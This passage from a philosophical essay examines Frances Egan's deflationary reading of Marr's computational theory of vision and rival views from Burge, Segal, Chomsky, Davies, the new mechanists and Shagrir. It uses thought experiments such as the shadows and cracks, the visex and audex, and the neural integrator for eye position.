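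Another argument is that a computational theory must be committed to a complete formal account of the process, even if nobody has worked it out yet. Without one, nobody could program the process, and the theory would not show how a physical system could carry it out. Until the account is ready, a theorist may refer to "the process that detects edges", but on Egan's view the phrase only picks out the process, as "the man in the corner" might pick out someone whose name we do not know.

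This argument shows that a formal description must exist, but not that the theory uses it to classify states. Egan herself made a similar point against Jerry Fodor, who argued that every science classifies things by causal powers that depend on their internal structure. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved today from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. Rocks and animals have internal structures too, but geologists and biologists classify them partly by their history. The case for individualism about vision therefore rests mainly on Egan's claim about the aim of the theory.

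Egan argues that we can describe Marr's mechanisms without mentioning their environment, even though he builds assumptions about the world into them. For instance, the process that recovers shape from motion has a built-in assumption that objects are rigid. Egan takes this to mean only that the mechanism works in a way that succeeds if most objects are rigid. The same mechanism could exist in a world where most objects are soft. It would get most shapes wrong there, and an animal that relied on it would probably not survive long.

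### What Marr wrote about edges and bars

Egan also argues that her reading fits Marr's text. Her main evidence is his formula for the retina's filter. Marr calls the formula a precise specification. He adds that what counts as a reasonable description depends on one's point of view, and that he accepts the formula as adequate from an information-processing point of view. Egan concludes from this that a theory at the computational level is a formal specification of a function.

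But the formula takes light intensities as its inputs, and light intensity is a physical quantity. In 1992, Egan described the function as taking arrays of intensity to rates of change of intensity. By 2014 she was describing it more abstractly, with inputs that represent numerical values over a matrix and outputs that represent rates of change over that matrix. The later description would also fit readings from a row of thermometers. Marr's version is less abstract, so his formula does not by itself show that the computational level leaves light out.

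The other example is the primal sketch, whose elements have names such as "edge" and "bar" that sound like things in the world. Egan points out that a single element does not reliably correspond to anything like an object's boundary. The processes that use these elements depend on their position, length, width and orientation. If three short bars lie end to end at the same angle, a grouping process can join them into a longer line, whether they come from a crack, a shadow or a row of stitches. Egan concludes that the theory treats the elements as uninterpreted structures.

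"Uninterpreted" is too strong a word for the elements of the primal sketch. If the sketch describes the image, as Egan herself insisted against Burge, its elements represent something, even if they do not represent objects. Egan is right that elements can vary reliably with features of an image without representing them, but the claim that these elements represent something rests on Marr's definition of the sketch as a representation of the image, not on a correlation.

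Marr's warning about the word "edge" also concerns an early stage of processing, before the results from filters of different sizes are combined. Egan acknowledges that the raw primal sketch, which combines them, is the first structure that correlates with important physical properties in our world. She also accepts that we can consistently interpret the 2½-D sketch as being about surfaces, and denies only that this interpretation is part of the theory.

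Marr's text cannot settle that last point, but her reading is hardest to apply to stereopsis, where his main result is about surfaces.

### From Maxwell's fluid to the gloss

Egan had already compared talk of content to Bohr's familiar picture of the atom. In 1992 she developed the idea that content works like a model in physics, using an example from electricity and magnetism. Michael Faraday had described electrical and magnetic forces in terms of lines running through space. James Clerk Maxwell represented these lines as liquid flowing through tubes. The liquid moves faster where a tube narrows, just as the force is stronger where the lines crowd together. Because the laws of the two systems correspond, we can use what we know about liquids to understand the unfamiliar theory, but it doesn't follow that magnetism is a liquid. In Egan's comparison, edges and depths correspond to the liquid.

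The comparison also explains why a device can have several interpretations without harm. We could perhaps map the states of a visual system to the batting averages of the New York Mets, but the theorist can ignore this mapping because they are trying to explain how people see.

The two cases differ in an important way, however, because there is no liquid in a magnetic field, whereas there really are surfaces in front of a person looking around, and her visual states would be of little use to her if they did not correspond to those surfaces. By 1999 Egan had acknowledged that the comparison with physics leaves out the most important use of content, which is to show that a formal theory answers the question psychologists began with.

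Egan's 1992 account also left the status of numbers unclear. It held that a computational theory specifies a mathematical function, but that an interpretation is not part of the theory. The adding box shows why these claims are hard to reconcile. The table of letters belongs to the theory, but it becomes a table of addition only when we pair the letters with numbers. If we paired A to E with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the same table would give products, and the entry taking B and C to D would mean 2 × 4 = 8. A theory that specifies addition therefore has to include some of the interpretation.

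Egan conceded in a 1999 footnote that specifying a mathematical function already gives computational states a kind of meaning. In 2014 she made this part of her view by separating mathematical content from cognitive content. Mathematical content can be a number, a vector or another mathematical object. It belongs to the theory, and computational states have it essentially.

Egan assigns cognitive content to an "intentional gloss" ("intentional" here means "about something"), an informal description that helps us see how the theory explains the capacity we asked about. The theory proper describes the vehicles, the processes that operate on them, the function they compute and the algorithm they use. In the shop, the theory proper would include the number 3 and the gloss the three dollars.

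In slides from 2018, Egan recommends straightforward realism about mathematical content, on the ground that a computational theory takes a system's states literally to represent the inputs and outputs of its function. Facchin (2021) objects in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that such contents fail requirements that any theory of content should meet. Shagrir also objects, arguing in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that what a system represents in the world helps determine which function it computes.

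The main idea has changed little since. Egan (2026) says in a *Brains Blog* precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* that computational theories should not presuppose representation or meaning, because they aim to provide a foundation for the study of mind. Such theories abstractly describe the causal organisation behind a cognitive capacity, and model the causal processes as mathematical ones.

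### Reaching for a cup

Egan's second main example comes from a theory of reaching that Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise published in 2005. Someone sits at a table, looks straight ahead and reaches for a cup. The theory divides the task into three computations:

1. The brain works out the position of the hand from the angles of the joints and signals from the muscles. It expresses this position in coordinates centred on the eyes.
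2. It subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the cup.
3. It converts the result into the changes of joint angle that will move the hand to the cup.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that two coordinates are enough. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the cup is at (5, 5), the second step gives

(5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4)

The hand has to move three units to the right and four units forward, which is five units in a straight line. Halfway there, the hand is at (3.5, 3) and the difference is (1.5, 2). The system keeps updating the difference until the difference is (0, 0).

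A sailor could do the same calculation. Suppose her ship is two miles east and one mile north of port, and a treasure lies five miles east and five miles north of port. She subtracts the ship's position from the treasure's and finds that she has to travel three miles east and four miles north. Egan uses the comparison to show that vector subtraction is not specific to any task or environment. It is also familiar mathematics, so anyone who learns that a brain circuit subtracts vectors can predict its output for positions that no experiment has tested.

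But a description that covers both the sailor and the arm does not explain how anyone picks up a cup. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) gives function-theoretic explanations the form "the system does *x* by computing *y* in context *z*". Here *x* is reaching for the cup, *y* is vector subtraction, and *z* is the person's normal environment. The explanation therefore also needs general facts about that environment, which Egan calls the ecological component of the theory. These facts explain why computing the function there amounts to exercising the capacity.

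Changing the environment shows what the ecological component does. Suppose the person puts on glasses that shift everything she sees one unit to the right. The cup now seems to be at (6, 5). Signals from her joints and muscles still indicate that her hand is at (2, 1), so the brain computes (6, 5) − (2, 1) = (4, 4), and the hand arrives one unit to the right of the cup. The subtraction is correct, but the reach fails because the position her eyes supply no longer matches the cup's actual position.

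Marr's filter likewise helps an animal to see only in a world where zero-crossings that coincide at several scales usually have a significant physical cause.

Egan has changed her mind about where such facts belong, or at least about how to describe it. In 1992 she treated them as a supplement to the theory, but in 2014 she counted them as part of the theory proper. In 2017 she cited *Computation and Content* for a fuller defence of the view that Marr's computational level includes them.

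Egan is closer to Burge than the phrase "a mathematical function" suggests. She agrees that the computational level has to mention surfaces and lighting to explain why vision works, but she denies that these facts determine what kind of computational state the visual system is in. She holds that the facts about the environment are, strictly speaking, enough to explain how the mechanism contributes to success, and that the gloss makes the explanation easier to follow.

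Egan's account also allows for two kinds of error. With the glasses, the brain computes its usual function but fails at the task of reaching, so we can say in the gloss that it misrepresents where the cup is. But if the person is drunk, the brain might give (3, 5) where the correct difference is (3, 4), and the hand would overshoot. This is a mathematical mistake, and we can identify it without mentioning cups, since (3, 5) is the wrong answer to the subtraction whatever the vectors stand for. Burge argued that a theory without content cannot explain inaccuracy. Egan can answer that mathematical content explains the second kind of error, and that the first kind is a failure at the task we wanted to explain.

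### Chomsky's stricter reading

The linguist Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan. In "Language and Nature" (1995), which Egan quotes and discusses, he says that the theory of vision uses no notion of content. Marr describes vision as a mapping from one representation to another, but Chomsky thinks the word "representation" here only names a type of internal structure, so we should not ask what the representations represent.

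Egan traces this use of "representation" to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A painting can be a unicorn picture without being a picture of any actual unicorn, because "unicorn picture" only describes the kind of picture it is. Similarly, Chomsky thinks someone might have the mental image of a rotating cube because a real cube is turning in front of her, because a series of brief displays produces the same effect, or because she is imagining one. The internal structure plays its role in her mental processes in each case, and Chomsky sees no need to look for an object it represents.

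For the adding box, Chomsky would keep the table of letters and drop the numbers. Egan objects that this makes the notion of a representation too broad, since all sorts of internal states come between an intelligent creature's inputs and its behaviour, and surely not all of them are representations. She also thinks he leaves out part of what computational theories contain, since to say that a mechanism computes a function just is to treat its inputs and outputs as representing mathematical objects.

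Chomsky could reply that the table already lists everything the box will do. This is quite convincing for a box with nine possible pairs of inputs. But a machine that accepts a thousand different values on each wire would need a table with a million entries. Saying that the machine adds covers all of them and connects them to everything we know about addition. Mathematical content is useful here even if it is not another cause of what the machine does.

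Egan accepts Chomsky's claim that talk of edges and depths is informal presentation, but they disagree about what it is for. Chomsky thinks notions such as solving a problem or making a mistake reflect our parochial interests and have no place in science. Egan replies that the capacities we want to explain, such as seeing what is where or understanding speech, are things people succeed or fail at. In *Reply to Matthen*, she says that a theory that abandons common-sense concepts must at some point "double back" and show that it has answered the questions common sense raised. The gloss does this for theories of cognition.

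Marr's examples of representations count against Chomsky, because numerals stand for numbers and the symbols in a musical score stand for sounds. Egan's notion of mathematical content fits the numerals well, but it would have to be broadened to cover the score.

### Functions without neural parts

The new mechanists, philosophers of science including David Kaplan, Carl Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini, object that a function alone does not explain a cognitive capacity. They think a model explains only to the extent that it reveals the causal structure of the mechanism responsible. Kaplan states this as the model–mechanism–mapping constraint (3M), which requires the variables in the model to correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations among the variables to correspond to causal relations among the parts.

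For the theory of reaching, this would mean finding things in the brain that correspond to the positions of the cup and the hand, and a causal process by which they produce something that corresponds to the difference between the two positions. Kaplan argues that without such a mapping, we cannot tell a model of how the brain does something from a model of how it might do it. For instance, a brain could produce the same movements by looking up each one in a stored list, without subtracting anything.

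Egan replies with a case in which neuroscientists have a detailed account of the mechanism, but it does not have the right sort of parts. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness, so the brain must somehow remember where the eyes are pointing. Sebastian Seung and his colleagues proposed that a network in the brainstem does this by integrating signals about eye velocity, which here means keeping a running total of them. If the eyes start at 0 and the signals move them 10 degrees to the right, 4 to the left and 3 to the right, the total goes from 10 to 6 to 9.

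Every unit in Seung's model network connects to every other unit, and any of them can receive the incoming signals. After each signal, the whole network settles into a new stable pattern of activity that corresponds to the eye's position. No single unit or smaller group of units stands for a position such as 9 degrees. The function's output therefore corresponds to a state of the entire network, so Egan concludes that the model fails Kaplan's test. She thinks this is not a good reason to deny that the model explains how we hold our eyes still.

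A mechanist might answer that a pattern of activity across a network is an organisational feature, which the constraint explicitly allows. Egan says that, read this loosely, the constraint requires only some mapping from neural states to the inputs and outputs of the function. She already accepts that much, since a system without such a mapping would not compute the function. Kaplan has also told her that only some of the variables need to correspond to parts. With both concessions, the two views are fairly close.

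There is still disagreement about whether a function can explain anything before we know how the brain computes it. Egan points out that we can explain a forest fire, though incompletely, by saying that somebody started it deliberately, without describing the chemistry of burning wood. Likewise, Ullman's theory of motion helps explain when people see an object's shape correctly and when they do not, although scientists know little about the neurons involved. The explanation relies largely on the fact that most objects are rigid. Egan accepts that a full explanation also needs the algorithm and the neural hardware, and that finding them would make us more confident that the theory is true.

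The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro raised a related worry about properties that very different physical systems can share. If the systems work in the same way, he argued, they are not really different cases. If they work in different ways, the only generalisations that cover them all will be trivial, such as that every mousetrap catches mice. Egan answers that although a pocket calculator and a human brain almost certainly add in different ways, knowing that both add lets us predict their outputs for an enormous range of inputs, which is not trivial.

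The mechanists also suspect that a mathematical function may merely describe what a system does. Kepler's laws describe the orbits of the planets, but the planets do not compute anything. Egan replies that a function-theoretic model makes a stronger claim: the system computes the function and thereby produces the observed pattern. The solar system has no cognitive capacities, so we have no reason to credit it with mathematical ones. This reply gives content a larger role than the word "gloss" suggests. We identify cognitive capacities such as seeing or grasping by what they are directed at in the world, and on Egan's account, a system's having such a capacity is part of what justifies treating it as computing.

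## Identical mechanisms in different surroundings

Burge and Egan can agree about every physical detail of a visual system and still disagree about what kind of state it is in. Philosophers have illustrated this disagreement by imagining mechanisms that stay physically the same while their surroundings change. In one case cracks replace the shadows on a wall, and in another part of a visual system has an exact copy in an auditory system.

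### Kinds of state and kinds of content

Individualism is the thesis that physical duplicates are always psychologically alike. It concerns how to sort mental states into kinds. Burge defines it, in a passage Egan quotes, as the view that the kinds of mental state a person or animal is in have no deep connection with the nature of its physical or social surroundings.

Individualists and their opponents disagree about whether a person's surroundings help to determine what kind of mental state the person is in, as a rock's origin helps to determine whether it is igneous. Both sides can accept that mental states are inside the head and that the surroundings cause them, since light from a cup has to reach the eye before anyone sees the cup.

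Physical duplicates share narrow content but can differ in wide content, which depends partly on their surroundings. Hilary Putnam's example is a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition. When someone on Earth and her duplicate on that planet each want a glass of what they call "water", they want different liquids, so their desires differ in wide content. If the desires also have something in common, such as the idea of a clear liquid that fills the lakes, that is their narrow content.

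Wide content counts against individualism only if psychology classifies states by their content, as Burge thinks vision science does. Gabriel Segal agreed that Marr's theory classifies states this way, but he argued in "Seeing What Is Not There" (1989) and "Defence of a Reasonable Individualism" (1991) that the contents are narrow, so he remained an individualist. Egan can accept both wide content and individualism because she denies that computational theories classify states by content.

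Egan finds wide content throughout Marr's theory. Marr said that states in the 2½-D sketch represent the orientation of surfaces, which they reliably correlate with in our world. The structures he called edges correlate with changes in the depth, orientation, illumination or reflectance of a surface, and on Egan's reading he took an edge to represent that at least one of these changes is present. He said that a structure represented a feature of the image only when it matched nothing definite in the scene, as with a single zero-crossing. This content is narrow because physical duplicates share their retinal images, and Egan calls it Marr's "content of last resort". She adds that in a world where every zero-crossing marked a physical edge, a theorist would say that zero-crossings represent edges, although the zero-crossings themselves would be the same as ours.

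### Shadows and cracks

Burge described his case in another 1986 paper and also used it in his argument about Marr. Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, retells it with a subject she names Sebastian. Sebastian often sees small shadows on a gently coloured surface. Occasionally he sees a crack of the same size, which looks the same to him, and takes it for a shadow. He never tells the two apart and has no tendency to try, for instance by running a finger over the surface. Burge holds that Sebastian acquires the concept of a shadow and is therefore mistaken about the cracks.

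Suppose Sebastian had instead lived in a world where there are plenty of cracks but light behaves so oddly that no shadows are visible. Whenever he would have seen a shadow in the first world, he sees a crack in the second. His eyes receive the same stimulation, and everything inside him is the same. Burge concludes that in the second world Sebastian acquires the concept of a crack and is normally right when he applies it.

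Burge's premise is that content depends partly on normal causes. He also relies here on the claim that perceptual states specify things in the world as such, for example as shadows, not merely as whatever causes the state.

The odd behaviour of light could undermine the claim that Sebastian is physically the same in both worlds. As Farkas notes, our bodies depend on the laws of nature, so a large change in the laws might change our bodies. But Burge does not need different laws, because light that arrives evenly from every side casts no visible shadows, and cracks would still show up if they were full of dark dust.

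Segal replied that Sebastian's state has the same content in both worlds. He called what it represents a "crackdow", a term that covers both shadows and cracks. The content is narrow because Sebastian's duplicates share it, even though it covers more things than the concept of a shadow does.

Burge and Segal therefore disagree about when Sebastian makes a mistake. If he meets a crack in the world of shadows, Burge says he misperceives it. Segal says he makes no mistake, because he represents it as a crackdow, and cracks are crackdows. Sebastian's behaviour cannot show who is right, because he responds to cracks and shadows in the same way.

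In a sentence that Egan quotes, Segal wrote that what a state represents is "tightly constrained by what is exploited at the next stage" of processing. If no later process treats shadows and cracks differently, there seems to be no reason to say the state represents one rather than the other.

Farkas supports Segal's reply with another pair of worlds. In one, nearly all the cracks that people meet are less than half a centimetre deep, and in the other they are all between half a centimetre and a centimetre deep. People cannot reliably tell these cracks apart by sight or touch, and they do not care about the difference. It would be strange to say that people in the first world have a concept that applies only to shallow cracks. If they did, then a person who met only young, cold cracks would have a concept of young, cold cracks. Farkas accuses Burge of assuming that any feature of the things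 around us can enter into our concepts just because it happens to be there.

Burge has a partial answer. He holds that perception tends to represent what mattered to an animal's ancestors, which would exclude the age of a crack. This helps less with shadows and cracks, because he also requires the perceiver to be able to discriminate what perception represents, and Sebastian can tell either one from a plain wall equally well.

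Segal's proposal has its own difficulty, because it requires all of Sebastian's possible duplicates to share a narrow content. The marks on the wall might be dark threads in a third world and pencil lines in a fourth, so that content would have to cover those too. Egan objected that such contents would be "wildly disjunctive", with an alternative for every possible normal cause. She doubted that they could explain later processing any better than a property of the image, such as a thin dark line.

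Farkas denies that "crackdow" is disjunctive. She says that all horses are stallions, mares or geldings, and that this does not make "horse" a disjunctive concept. But horses have much in common besides their looks, whereas shadows, cracks, threads and pencil lines may have little in common except that they look alike.

If Egan is right about what Marr's edges represent, a content cannot be bad just because it is disjunctive. Her list of changes in depth, orientation, illumination and reflectance covers both shadows and cracks. So in our own world, where both are common, we would assign Marr's edges a content quite like Segal's. But Egan's list includes only the normal causes in our environment, while Segal's has to cover the normal causes for every possible duplicate.

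Egan does not need a content that all duplicates share. In 1999 she considered a world in which light travels along bent paths. The mechanism for stereopsis would compute the same mathematical output there, but we could no longer interpret that output as depth. She thinks we may not be able to say what the mechanism's states would represent in an alien environment, and suggests that they might represent only features of the retinal image. She can likewise say that Sebastian's state represents different things in the two worlds but is the same computational state in both.

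### Theories, evidence and error

Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, accepts part of Burge's conclusion but limits how a theorist may use it. Suppose an internal signal runs from 1 to 5 according to the darkness of a mark. In the world of shadows, a signal of 3 might occur when an object blocks 60 per cent of the light, and in the world of cracks, when a crack is three millimetres deep. Theorists in the two worlds would pair the same signals with different quantities, and each pairing would help explain how people in that world get information about their surroundings.

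Morton thinks such a situation could justify two different computational theories of one physical system, provided the rest of the visual system's processing also made sense under the new interpretation. He finds concrete cases hard to imagine and Burge's examples unconvincing, but he does not think the idea is impossible.

Morton insists that within each theory a neural state must always have the same interpretation. A theorist in the world of shadows cannot say that a signal of 3 represents a shadow on Monday and a crack on Tuesday, just because Sebastian is looking at a crack on Tuesday. If she could, every perception would be true, and her explanation of why perception succeeds would be trivial. Burge can accept this rule, since he also wants to say that Sebastian is wrong about the occasional crack.

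Burge had also argued from Marr's method, which was to look at what people reliably detect before deciding what their visual states represent. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, replies that facts about the environment may be evidence for a state's content without helping to determine it. He imagines psychologists who study an unfamiliar species and believe that the contents of its visual states depend entirely on its brain. They would still have to find out which features of its surroundings the species can detect, and under what conditions. Similarly, a locksmith can work out the shape of a missing key by examining the lock, although destroying the lock would not change the key's shape.

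This is a good reply to the argument from Marr's method, because Burge and his opponents would both expect a vision scientist to study the environment. The reply does not explain what the states of duplicates represent. Francescotti suggests that a person in unfamiliar surroundings may misrepresent them most of the time. Marr assumed that the typical human visual system gets things right, which allows for individuals whose visual systems usually get things wrong.

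The suggestion is plausible for someone who grew up among shadows and wakes up among cracks. It is harder to apply to Sebastian, who has spent his whole life among cracks, and harder still if his ancestors lived there too. If his state represents shadows in both worlds, his life among cracks is full of errors, but it could equally represent cracks in both, and then a life among shadows would be full of errors. Nothing about his body favours either answer. Segal's "crackdow" avoids this choice, so it is the stronger individualist reply to Burge's original case.

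Lawrence Shapiro (1997), in *A Clearer Vision*, argues against Egan that she makes Marr's theory individualistic only by treating the goals of computational psychology as those of its algorithmic level. He thinks the computational level is essential to explaining vision, and that its explanations refer to content and to the surroundings. In Sebastian's case, a procedure for finding dark marks would be the same in both worlds, but an explanation of why it is useful would have to mention shadows in one world and cracks in the other.

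Since 2014, Egan has counted general facts about the environment as part of the theory proper, so she can accept much of what Shapiro says about explanation. She would still deny that these facts make Sebastian's computational states different.

### The visex and the audex

In "Individualism and Perceptual Content" (1991), Martin Davies considered a case in which the surroundings that differ are inside the head. He imagined a component of a visual system, the visex, that calculates depth from the disparity between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component, the audex, is part of another creature's auditory system and represents certain properties of sound.

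Suppose both components subtract one number from another. The visex receives 7 and 4 as the positions of a dot in the two retinal images and outputs 3, which later processes can use to compute the dot's distance. The audex receives 7 and 4 as the times at which a sound reaches the creature's two ears and outputs 3, which later processes can use to compute where the sound came from.

Davies used the case to argue against individualism about computational mechanisms. In his view, the visex and the audex compute different things because the visex computes depth and the audex computes a property of sound. Shagrir attributes to both Davies and Burge the general principle that systems with different contents are computationally different, even if they have the same formal structure.

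Egan used the same example to argue the opposite. If we swapped the two components, neither creature would behave differently and nothing else inside their heads would change, because each new part would do exactly what the old one did. She concludes that the visex and the audex are computationally the same mechanism.

The swap does not settle the dispute, because Egan and Davies can accept every step of the story and disagree only about whether the two components perform the same computation. Egan agrees that the visex would have a different content once it was part of an auditory system. Davies can agree that neither creature would notice the change, since the parts are physically identical. Both also assume that the components have the same formal structure, which Shagrir later questioned by altering the example.

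The visex and the audex also test individualism less directly than the shadows and cracks do. They belong to creatures with different brains, so the creatures are not duplicates. An individualist can therefore say that the two components are of different kinds because of what surrounds them in the head. Egan herself points out that her way of classifying mechanisms ignores the rest of the organism as well as the outside world, which is more than individualism requires. She says that, for the component, the organism is "just so much environment".

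It follows that the computational states of a visual system are not essentially visual. Shapiro and Keith Butler both regarded this as close to a refutation of Egan's position, although Butler's *Individualism and Marr's Computational Theory of Vision* (1996) denies that Marr's theory gives us any reason to reject individualism. Egan accepts the consequence and says that a visual state is simply one to which we assign visual content in its actual environment. She compares this with Chomsky's suggestion that another organism might use the brain state behind a person's language to move around.

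Egan thinks that real brains probably contain something like the visex and the audex. Marr's filter smooths a signal and finds where it changes, which would be useful for any of the senses. In hearing, it could mark when a sound gets louder. Egan cites no physiological evidence that each sense has such a filter, and two filters can compute the same function without being physically identical. Still, a scientist who understood the filter in vision would understandably want to use the same description for hearing.

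She argues more generally that we should prefer narrow classification, other things being equal, because the less we take a mechanism's surroundings into account when we classify it, the more systems our generalisations will cover. Narrow classification also requires us to describe the mechanism and its surroundings separately. Physicists explain the movement of a body on a slope, or of a leaf in a storm, by combining separate factors, so they can work out what would have happened if one factor had been different.

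Classifying by content also groups different systems together, however. "Computes depth" applies to the visex and to processes that recover depth from motion, even though those processes use different data and a different method. "Subtracts" groups the visex with the audex instead. Each description groups systems that the other separates, and we cannot choose between them just by counting the systems they cover.

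### What the verdicts depend on

In the table, "computation" means the kind of computational state or mechanism that a theory should recognise. All sides can accept that the same mathematical description is true of both members of each pair.

| | Shadows and cracks: content | Shadows and cracks: computation | Visex and audex: content | Visex and audex: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | Different | Different | Different | Different |
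| Segal | Same | Same | Probably different | Probably different |
| Davies | Can differ | Different if content differs | Different | Different |
| Egan | Different | Same | Different | Same |

Burge and Segal argued about the shadows and cracks, and Davies and Egan about the visex and audex. The other entries apply each author's general principles. Segal's probable verdict on the visex and audex is inferred from his remark that content depends on what the next stage of processing exploits, since that stage is visual in one creature and auditory in the other.

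The two sides do not predict different observations in any of these cases. Each philosopher's verdicts follow from what they think gives a state its content and whether they think a computational theory classifies states by content. The cases help reveal what someone believes about these questions, but a person who rejects Burge's or Egan's principles has no reason to accept the verdicts that follow from them.

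Further support would have to come from what a computational theory is supposed to explain. To explain why the visex would work as a spare part for the audex, we need a description that applies to both, but to explain how a person sees that a wall is two metres away, we have to mention distance at some point. Burge's conclusion follows only if the second explanation belongs to the computational theory and requires classifying states by what they represent. Egan has to show that we can give that explanation by combining a narrow description of the mechanism with facts about its surroundings.

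## Why this function and not another

Oron Shagrir's *Marr on computational-level theories* gives an account of how a mathematical description of a mechanism and facts about its surroundings can together explain success. Like Egan, Shagrir takes the "what" element of a computational theory to specify a mathematical function. He advances three theses about the "why" element: it plays an explanatory role, it explains why the function suits the task, and it does so by showing that relations among the representing cells resemble mathematical relations among the things those cells represent.

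Stereopsis shows most clearly why such an explanation is needed. A complete description of the algorithm and the nerve cells would explain how the visual system pairs the dots in two images, but not why that way of pairing them gives the right distances. Marr wrote that nothing in the images alone rules out matching a dot in one with almost any dot in the other. He said the real question is "Why might something like that work?" His answer was that matter is cohesive and surfaces are mostly smooth. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky objects, where depth changes almost everywhere. Even if a visual system there could find a pairing that obeyed Marr's rules, we would have no reason to expect it to be correct.

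This supports the first two theses, which Egan could accept. The third is more controversial, because one can explain a mechanism's success by citing its environment without claiming that anything inside the mechanism resembles anything outside it.

### What has to resemble what

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) illustrates the resemblance with a family tree in which a double arrow joins each married couple. Being married and being joined by an arrow are both symmetric relations, though otherwise not much alike. If Ann is married to Jack, then Jack is married to Ann, and the arrow likewise joins each to the other.

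Shagrir calls this kind of match "mirroring". A process inside a system turns an input x into an output y. We pair x with something outside the system, x\*, and y with something else, y\*. The process mirrors an outside relation R if

the process turns x into y if and only if x\* bears R to y\*

for all the inputs and outputs. The process and the relation can be physically quite different as long as they have the same mathematical form. Shagrir expects real cases to fit this definition only approximately.

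Mirroring does not require the inputs and outputs to represent anything. When they also represent the things we paired them with, Shagrir says the system *models* those things.

### Edges inside and outside

The row of six light sensors gives a simple example. Suppose a light of strength 100 falls evenly on a dark object, which reflects 10 per cent of it, and on the wall behind the object, which reflects 50 per cent.

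| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflectance of the surface | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second difference of reflectance | | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | |
| Sensor reading | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference of readings | | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | |

If we pair each reading with the reflectance one hundredth its size, the two sets of second differences match in the same way, and both change sign at the object's boundary. Marr's filter does something similar with a whole image. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, say that the filter's zero-crossings reflect sharp changes in the light from the scene, which often occur along physical edges.

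That last fact depends on what the world is like. Marr and Hildreth assumed that changes of intensity come from discontinuities in surfaces or from boundaries of reflectance or illumination. In Morton's account of Marr, such physical assumptions pick out the features of an image that reliably indicate the geometry of surfaces. Without them, the filter could match the light perfectly and still be useless for finding objects. For example, if everything in a room were the same shade of white and light came evenly from all sides, the outlines of objects would produce hardly any change in the light for the filter to detect.

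So the explanation of edge detection has two parts. The filter's output corresponds to changes in the light, which is a clear case of mirroring. Changes in the light, in turn, usually correspond to something physical, but this is closer to an ordinary correlation, since a shadow can produce the same change of light as the edge of a cup.

Bechtel and Shagrir say that the link between sharp changes and edges explains why the visual system computes derivatives and not, for example, factorisations or exponentials. Factorisation would be a bad choice. Three neighbouring sensors pointed at a plain wall might read 47, 48 and 49, which have one, five and two prime factors, so a system that counted prime factors would register big changes where there are none.

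Exponentiation is harder to exclude. A system that squared its readings would also mirror something, namely the square of the light's intensity, and any function of the light has an outside counterpart like this. We can reject squaring because a large square does not indicate an edge. Bechtel and Shagrir therefore require the mirrored relation to be relevant to the task, and in this example relevance explains better than resemblance why one function is better than another.

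### Two degrees of eye movement

Shagrir's best example comes from the control of eye movements. When you turn your head while looking at something, your eyes turn the other way at the same speed, which keeps the scene steady on the retina. The organs of balance in the inner ear supply velocity signals, but the cells that drive the eye muscles also need a signal for the position in which to hold the eyes. A brainstem network called the neural integrator produces this position signal by adding up the velocity signals over time. Seung's network, which Egan used in her reply to the mechanists, is a model of this system.

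Suppose the network receives a signal for 10 degrees per second that lasts for 0.2 seconds. It stores a shift of

10 × 0.2 = 2 degrees

The same rule applies to the eye. If it turns at 10 degrees per second for 0.2 seconds, it moves 2 degrees. When the velocity v varies, both the stored shift and the eye's actual shift are the integral of velocity over time, ∫ v dt. Mathematical integration therefore describes both the activity of the nerve cells and the movement of the eye.

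To see why the match matters, compare the integrator with an imaginary network that stores only the highest velocity signal it has received.

| Velocity and duration | Shift of the eye | Stored by the integrator | Stored by the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°/s for 0.2 s | 2° | 2 | 10 |
| 10°/s for 0.1 s | 1° | 1 | 10 |
| 5°/s for 0.4 s | 2° | 2 | 5 |

The other network stores 10 after a shift of either 1 or 2 degrees, so no later process could recover the eye's position from that number alone, however it scaled the number. The integrator's output, by contrast, determines where the muscles hold the eye.

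Unlike in edge detection, the mathematical relation outside the network here would be the same in any environment, because velocity added up over time gives a change of position wherever things move. The facts that could have been different are about the body. If the eye muscles weakened, for instance, the signal that used to hold the eye at 2 degrees might hold it at only 1.5.

Between movements, the network holds the eyes still by maintaining a constant pattern of activity, which is different for each eye position. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, reinterpreted existing data as evidence that these patterns form a line on which the network settles. Neighbouring points on the line correspond to neighbouring eye positions, so the network works somewhat like a map. Shagrir (2012), in *Structural representations and the brain*, used research on eye movements to challenge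 William Ramsey's suggestion that classical theories of cognition posit structural representations like this but newer ones, such as neural-network models, do not.

The map is imperfect. When people try to hold their gaze in the dark, their eyes usually drift by less than a degree per second. If damage impairs the memory, the eyes keep drifting back to a resting point. For example, the stored shift might fall from 2 degrees to 1 when the eye should stay at 2. Performance gets worse as the network matches the correct eye position less closely.

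This supports the idea in *Structural representations* that structural similarity can be a "fuel of success" for a system that exploits it. *Structural representations* relies on an interventionist account of causes, on which we test whether one thing matters to another by asking what would happen to the second if we changed the first. A sceptic could reply that the damage affects the signals to the muscles, and that the loss of resemblance is not a further cause. But we still need the comparison with the eye to explain why the altered signals are the wrong ones.

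### Discovering the function

Shagrir (2018), in *The Brain as an Input–Output Model of the World*, says that resemblance also helps scientists discover which function a system computes. Physiologists had evidence that the eye-movement system turns velocity signals into position signals. Because they already knew how velocity and position are related, they quickly inferred that the network between the two signals integrates.

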